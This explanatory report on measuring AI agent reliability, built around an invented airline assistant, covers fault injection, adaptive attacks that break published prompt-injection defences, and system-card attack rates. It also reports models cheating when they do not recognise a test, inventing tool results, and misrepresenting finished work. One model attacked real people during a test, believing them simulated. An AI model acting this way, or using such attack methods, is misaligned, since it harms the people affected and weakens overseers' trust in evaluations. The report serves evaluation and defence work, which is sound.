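A task's score is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of its outcomes, p̂(1 − p̂), to the largest possible variance, 0.25. It is 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. At p̂ = 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is only useful alongside accuracy. With only five runs, the metric also tends to overstate an agent's consistency. If a task's true success rate is 0.9, all five runs will succeed 59% of the time, giving a score of 1. The average score is about 0.71, whereas the true rate would give 0.64. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, explains that the metric describes the observed runs and does not estimate the underlying rate. It also corrects an error in the preprint, whose formula gave a score of zero to any task where one or more runs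 differed from the rest.

### How the study introduced faults

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web, running code and reading files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have sound answer keys. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where that setting was available. They also had GPT-4o reword each request five ways, imitating real users' typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

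Another test changed the format of tools and their replies without changing the content. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts accounted for 30% of the faults, server errors for 25%, rate-limit refusals for 20%, and network failures for 15%. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies.

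This test is milder than the fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published outline of the program, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only about one time in ten, so the agent itself would encounter a fault on about 2% of its calls.

The outline also returns an error without carrying out the action. A harder case for the invented airline is when a refund goes through but the agent never receives the confirmation. If the agent tries again, it may pay the passenger twice. Testers can create this fault in a copy of the booking system by processing the refund and withholding the reply, and then check how much money the passenger received.

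In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat fault injection as a form of accelerated testing, which concentrates on conditions that random testing would rarely encounter. It is meant to show how performance deteriorates and whether the system detects, contains and recovers from a fault. They also recommend reporting how often all repeated runs succeed, with correct final records and no unwanted side effects. By that standard, an agent that refunds a passenger twice has failed, even if its reply to the passenger is perfect.

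### What the study found

| Range across the 15 agents | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to altered formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. However, reliability and accuracy scores are hard to compare, because even an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, which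 leaves reliability less room to rise.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The order can matter to an auditor even when the result is right. For example, the invented airline may require its assistant to check a passenger's identity before opening a booking.

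Most agents tolerated technical faults well. Twelve of the 15 scored at least 0.95, though the test was mild, which probably helped. Only two scored that high when requests were reworded. Rewording caused larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because τ-bench gives agents few valid actions to choose from, while on GAIA an agent that reads the question slightly differently can start a different web search.

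Newer models were better calibrated, but calibration does not show which tasks will fail. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no warning of any particular failure. Discrimination measures that ability:

discrimination = share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence

A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and sometimes worsened. The agent with the highest accuracy on the dashboard, 80.0%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54. If the invented airline sent staff the tenth of conversations in which that agent was least confident, it would probably catch little more than a tenth of the failures.

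### Why safety is outside the average

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On the airline tasks, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists violations in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, yet the safety score is 0.96.

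An agent that did something disastrous in 1% of tasks would get a safety score of 0.99, higher than the 0.985 for an agent that committed only minor violations in 6% of tasks. Averaging safety with consistency and robustness would further obscure the disasters, so Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint. The newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. An airline could refuse to release any version of its agent that issues an unauthorised refund in testing, however well it performs otherwise.

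### Whether better models make reliability testing redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which engineers can find and block or repair, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Some people argue that making models more capable will also make them reliable, but Rabanser and colleagues accept this only at perfect accuracy, where an agent is consistent and can justifiably be fully confident. Current agents haven't reached that level on realistic tasks.

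Their data partly support the objection, because the six most accurate agents on the dashboard are also the six most reliable. This overlap is partly arithmetic, since the results of an agent that nearly always succeeds cannot vary much. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to reliability among agents with similar success rates. One agent with 50.3% accuracy has a reliability score of 0.80, while another with 52.8% accuracy scores 0.73.

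A high score isn't always desirable either. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues say that users can leave out metrics that conflict with their goals.

The study also used only two benchmarks, which cover few of the tasks that agents do. It ran each model in only one agent design per benchmark, so different surrounding software could change the results. GPT-4o graded safety, so its mistakes affect those scores. The study set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

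### Results for newer models

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models. Other tests cover newer models but are smaller and measure fewer aspects of reliability. Toloka, a data company, reported in *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* that GPT-5.6 had a lower overall pass rate than GPT-5.5 on the same agent tasks and succeeded less consistently across repeated runs. Toloka collected the two sets of results at different times, so unseen changes in the providers' systems may explain part of the difference.

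*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks, which it labels "go", "divert" or "stop". On "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at every task it solved at least once. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash showed the opposite pattern. On "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one attempt at every task, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, got all three attempts right on 11% of tasks. An agent's consistency on one kind of request is therefore weak evidence of its consistency on another, so the invented airline would need to run repeated tests on refunds, rebookings and baggage claims separately.

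## Measuring performance against adversarial inputs

Attacks are deliberate, unlike tool failures and clumsy wording. Someone who wants an undeserved refund from the invented airline can try many messages and reuse the one that works. The airline therefore needs to know the worst result an attacker can get, which an average over many messages doesn't show.

A fixed list of attacks can only understate that worst result. Suppose the airline's testers try 100 forged policy documents and the assistant pays out on one of them, a success rate of 1%. An attacker who has that one document may succeed nearly every time, and a better forgery may exist that nobody put on the list. As long as the attacker could have made every attack on the list,

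average success on the list ≤ success of the best attack on the list ≤ success of the best attack within reach

### Describing the attacker

Testers first write down which attacker they have in mind. Security engineers call this description a threat model.

| Part of the threat model | The invented airline's refund test |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a refund that the fare rules don't allow |
| Knowledge | Has read the fare rules and knows how the filter works |
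| Access | Types in the chat window, attaches documents, sees only the replies |
| Budget | 100 conversations |
| Success | The booking system pays out money that the passenger isn't owed |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. The most powerful attacker can inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. A weaker one can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs. The weakest sees only the finished text. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* assumes this last level for one of its automated attacks. The invented airline's passengers also see only text, but if the airline used a model that anyone can download, an attacker could study a private copy with full access and then use what they learned in the airline's chat window.

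Testers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak. Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped one defence, MELON, which runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it.

They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, to learn whether each defence works rather than how much computing power it takes to break. The airline has more reason to set a limit, because a fraudster won't spend $5,000 to get a $300 refund, although a group that shares a working trick might.

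Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a successful attack prevents arguments afterwards. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have broken the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. The company concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information already public. In the airline's test, an attack succeeds only when money leaves the account, so a promise of a refund in the chat does not count, though it is embarrassing.

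Automatic graders need extra care in adversarial testing, because a program that searches thousands of inputs for one that scores highly will tend to find the grader's mistakes as well as the system's. Nasr and colleagues warn that inputs designed to fool a model can also fool the model grading its output, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

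For a classifier f, testers specify which changes δ an attacker may make to an input, such as altering each pixel of a picture by no more than a small amount. An input then counts as right only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change:

accuracy under attack = (1/n) × Σ min over permitted δ of [f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker changes them. Nobody can try every change to an input, so testers search for damaging ones, and any they miss make the classifier look better than it is. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 pictures right. One attack makes it fail on 300 of those and another on 250, with 100 pictures in both groups. Accuracy is 65% under the first attack and 70% under the second, but an attacker who can choose either one for each picture reduces it to 50%.

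For language models and agents, testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their stated goal. An assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers should also run ordinary requests with the same settings and report how many of those fail.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from comparing them. One problem is how testers collect attacks. Suppose two assistants are each vulnerable to 40% of all possible attacks, and whether an attack works on one is independent of whether it works on the other. If testers use only attacks that have already worked on the first assistant, the attack success rate will be 100% for the first and 40% for the second, even though the two are equally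 vulnerable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed test made of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to give forbidden help. OpenAI had attacker programs write the prompts and told the programs to target GPT models. The card says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because the prompts were designed to break earlier models. Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead on the test may therefore come from the choice of prompts.

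### How attempts add up

The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is again pass@k, 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is now the attacker's chance of success on each attempt. At 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 5%, the invented airline would need to reduce the attacker's success rate to about 0.05% per attempt. If the rate stayed at 1%, locking an account after five refused claims would cut the risk to 4.9% per account, but an attacker with 20 accounts could still make 100 attempts and have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

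As with ordinary tasks, some scenarios are harder than others, so attempts are seldom independent. With S scenarios, and qₛ the chance per attempt in scenario s, the average is

attack success rate within k attempts = (1/S) × Σ [1 − (1 − qₛ)^k]

An average attack success rate of 1% per attempt could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never succeed in the rest. In that case, 100 attempts at each scenario would still breach only 1% of them.

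Figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% within ten attempts. A persistent attacker is therefore much more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests, but less likely than the simple formula predicts. The calculation is even harder if the attacker learns from each refusal, so testers have to run as many attempts as the threat model allows.

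### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers learned to distrust fixed attacks through work on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes that people hardly notice. Nasr and colleagues recount that leading conferences published many defences that other researchers soon broke with variants of known attacks. Simple programs that used little computing power were far better than people at attacking these classifiers.

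In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which helped standardize testing by combining several attacks that need no tuning for each model. Croce and others also launched RobustBench, a benchmark that ranks classifiers under common rules. With a shared attack, researchers are less likely to test their own defences too gently, but a classifier that withstands it could still fall to an attack designed for that classifier.

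According to Nasr and colleagues, testing of language models then fell behind this standard. Many researchers reused lists of old attacks or ran general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. To find out how much this mattered, the group chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work against each of 12 published defences. In each attack, a program or a person tried inputs and used the results to improve the next ones.

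The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, though the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. Two defences that reword or rearrange the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. For four separate filters, the rate was above 90% for three and 71% for the fourth.

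A low success rate for known attacks is very weak evidence that new ones will fail. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter in Claude Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that the filter works against that technique, but an attacker would next look for another.

Some of these attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. In the filter tests, for example, the attack program received the filter's confidence score, which no passenger would see. But people with limited information about the defences also broke them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers. The invented airline probably faces many more of these than experts.

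Training a model on a fixed collection of attacks didn't protect it from new ones. Training gave image classifiers real robustness only when the program kept searching for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it uses to both train and test its models.

### Human red teams and automated attackers

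A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. Nasr and colleagues held an online red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every case on a selected set of scenarios and defences. An automated search succeeded in 69% of the same cases. People can invent new kinds of deception, while a program mostly varies the kinds its designers gave it. But the human result combined the best efforts of hundreds of people, so a company that hires three testers for a week shouldn't expect the same coverage.

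People are also slow, which is one reason Google DeepMind (2025) gives for building an automated attacker to probe its Gemini models. But automated attacks can require many queries. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known program that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a single short attack phrase. The invented assistant handles fewer than half that many conversations in a month.

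Programs have a clearer advantage over human testers in repeatability. A tester can run the same automated attacker with the same budget against two versions of a system. A human team remembers what worked last time, so its second round is a different and usually harder test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind's researchers run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

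*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends repeating red teaming regularly, especially after a structural change to the application. The invented airline could run an automated attacker before each release and bring in human testers when it adds a tool or a new source of documents. It can then add any trick they discover to the automated test, which can try thousands of variations.

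### Prompt injection in recent system cards

Prompt injection uses planted instructions to make a system do something its owner or user didn't ask for. The user types the instructions in a direct injection, while in an indirect one someone hides them in material the system reads, such as an email, a web page or an attachment. Developers report their test results in the system cards they publish with their models, but the figures measure different things.

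| Model and task | Safeguards | What the figure counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Off | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Off | Any of 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | On | Any of 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, using a web browser | Off | One attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, using a web browser | On | One attempt | 0.5% |
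| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tools and computer use | On | Any of 15 attempts | 8.5% |

Readers can't use these rows to rank the models, because the tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts all differ. The task alone can change the result completely. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

The Opus 4.8 figures come from 129 test environments, and VentureBeat notes that Anthropic also gives the share of environments in which at least one attempt worked. A low success rate is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it is measured per attempt or per environment. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios breached, the model did extremely well. But if it is the rate per attempt, and attempts are independent,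 an attacker who made all 200 would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted indirect injections from GPT-Red 99.79% of the time, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan supplied a second test, a set of 1,810 attacks from its public arena. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

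Attack success therefore fell by a factor of about 18 against GPT-Red, but only about three against Gray Swan's attacks. If attempts are independent, counting them in groups of 15 explains very little of this difference. A likelier explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red. Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attackers, but even its 8.5% may be too low, because the attacks predate Astra's release and nobody had adapted them to it.

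Results for one model also don't carry over to others in the same family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If the invented airline rented Sol and let it read attachments, Astra's 99.79% would understate the risk.

Disclosure also varies. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and other services. The Astra card drops that test because recent models score too well for it to distinguish between them. It adds an outside attacker and a result for repeated attempts, both of which are more useful to a buyer.

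The safeguard setting matters because effective filters can hide weaknesses in the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same model with different safeguards. With all of them on, it refused every request in a set about evading biological screening. With the separate filters off, an early version rarely refused, and OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every time. The airline's testers should likewise attack the assistant with its filter on, since that is what attackers will face, and then with it off, to see what happens if someone gets past the filter.

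### Reporting an attack that failed

When no attack succeeds, testers have learned only that a particular attacker, with a particular level of knowledge and budget, failed. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Anthropic was similarly careful in June 2026, when it called breaking Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

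The invented airline could report that three testers, who knew the fare rules and the filter's design, spent 60 hours and 2,000 conversations trying to get an unauthorised refund and never succeeded. Readers can judge from this how hard the testers tried. The claim "The assistant resists fraud" would omit that information, and it would become false as soon as someone else got such a refund. Neither statement can be used to predict how often the assistant will fail with ordinary passengers.

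The airline can make a stronger promise when safety doesn't depend on how the model responds. If the refund tool uses the booking record to calculate what each passenger is owed and refuses to pay more, no message to the assistant can increase the payment. An attacker would have to find a fault in the tool or falsify the record, and the airline can test conventional software for both.

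## Estimating rare failures and forecasting behaviour before release

Before the invented airline switches to a new version of its assistant, its managers want to know how often that version will fail with ordinary passengers. They can use a graded sample to estimate the rate of common failures. Other failures are so rare that a test of practical size will probably miss them, but with 100,000 conversations a month, some passengers will still encounter them.

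### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the testers grade 3,000 representative conversations for one serious failure, telling passengers that they don't need a visa when they do. They find none. If each conversation has a probability p of this failure, the chance of finding none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

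Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 3,000 tests the bound is 0.1%, so the airline's hypothetical assistant could still give the wrong visa advice up to 100 times a month. To lower the bound to one failure a month, the airline would have to grade 300,000 conversations, or three months of traffic, without finding a failure. If it found one, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n.

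The bound depends on the conversations being independent and representative, and on the grader catching every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 100 a month to 125.

### Testing risky conversations more often

If testers know roughly which kinds of conversation contain the failures, they can oversample those conversations and reweight the results, as with the less widely used languages. Suppose 2% of the invented airline's conversations mention visas or passports, and the testers draw 1,500 conversations from that group and 1,500 from the rest. Each group's weight is its share of traffic divided by its share of the sample, which gives 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for the visa and passport conversations and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for the others.

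estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ weight × (1 if failed, 0 if not)

If 15 visa conversations fail and no others do, the estimate is 15 × 0.04 / 3,000, or 0.02%. That is about 20 failures a month, with a 95% interval from 12 to 33. A plain random sample of 3,000 would have included only about 60 visa conversations, with a 55% chance that none of them failed.

The drawback is weaker evidence about the other conversations. Even if a sample of 1,500 of them contains no failures, there could still be almost 200 failures a month among all of them. A single failure in the sample would add 65 a month to the estimate, because each sampled conversation represents 65.

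*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's outputs. A model may answer one message acceptably thousands of times before it answers badly. The researchers gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next word. When it instead answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

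To avoid generating so many answers, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common. They sample k answers from the altered model and correct for the change:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(answer) / q(answer)] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Here p is the original model's probability of writing that answer and q is the altered model's. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of an answer. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 took only 500 answers.

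Such an estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. Another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. The method also requires access to the model's parameters. The invented airline rents its model, so only its supplier could use the method.

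### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities can differ enormously even when every reply in the test was acceptable. A larger set of queries will usually include some riskier ones, and the method estimates how much riskier:

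1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by generating many replies or by calculating the model's probability of one particular reply.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

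The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives the straight line. With this shape, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

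In this invented example, the airline has measured the first two rows and extrapolated the others, multiplying −ln p by 0.6 each time:

| Conversations | −ln p of the riskiest | Chance that the riskiest one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

To forecast the chance of at least one failure in a month, the testers would combine the probabilities for all the conversations:

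chance of at least one failure = 1 − Π (1 − pᵢ)

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across the study, they extrapolated by a factor of up to about 1,000.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some of the rest were far off, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

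Forecasts were more accurate in an experiment without attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under many system prompts. The researchers forecast how high the probability of choosing an answer such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown would get under any of the prompts. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve.

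The method assumes that queries after release come from the same mix as the test queries, so it can't predict what will happen when attackers adapt or passengers start asking about something new. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the shape of the extreme tail. With only ten points, another set of test queries could give a noticeably different line, and the method gives no margin of error for its forecast. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested.

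### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The methods so far need someone to choose which failure to look for. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a broader approach that OpenAI developed, called deployment simulation. It measures the replies a candidate model would have given in real past conversations:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying information. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
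2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. A grading model checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with that behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grading model checks real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, a passenger may have told the invented airline's current assistant about a cancelled flight and then asked who pays for the hotel. The candidate receives the conversation up to that question and answers it, but the passenger never sees the answer. The test has to stop there because the passenger's next message in the log responds to the current assistant's answer. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

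The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented tool results and false claims to have finished a task. The data excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to either.

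### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases where the true rate changed by at least half and both methods applied, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

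Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct forecasts out of only 13. Three of the six errors for the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model produced such content in response to those prompts, so the test showed no change while the rate in real use rose or fell. Excluding those three cases would leave 9 and 7 correct forecasts out of 10. But missing such changes is a real weakness of a small set of hard prompts, and one that a large random sample is less likely to have.

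Forecasting the actual rate is harder:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

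The first two forecasts were very accurate. The last was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer estimate.

Deployment simulation gave a better forecast than that simple assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Its forecast was better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so one sensible use of the method is to investigate large predicted changes before release.

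Across three of the deployments, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, and a forecast can get a high correlation largely by ranking common behaviours above rare ones.

Not all of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before release, either. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved its method and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before any team member looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the comparison, both of which had favoured deployment simulation.

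To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 generate new replies in its own past conversations with users. Because the users' requests were unchanged, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the test environment. Differences between the test and real environments caused most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

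The audit for new misbehaviour has a shorter track record. The browser-as-calculator trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later ran it on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. If the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out new behaviours more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. For a single known behaviour and a perfect grader, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one in 233,000 from the same number of conversations.

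### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A test predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which records of its own work came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests, and 5.38% of production conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the production conversations it mislabelled involved schoolwork or users trying out the model. For simulated deployments, the share labelled as tests and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of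 their production values.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and tentative. The 34% may also understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't recognise a test, since it could have recognised some of the tests without the added line.

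Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test.

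In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider weakening of the properties that let people oversee AI systems. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected.

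Testers can't measure evaluation awareness just by counting how often a model mentions it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers should also report how much awareness changes behaviour, which Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2 mostly leave out.

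Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that in reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real.

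The invented airline can reduce the problem by replaying real passengers' messages and removing obvious clues, such as bookings in the name of "Test Passenger".

### Simulating the tools

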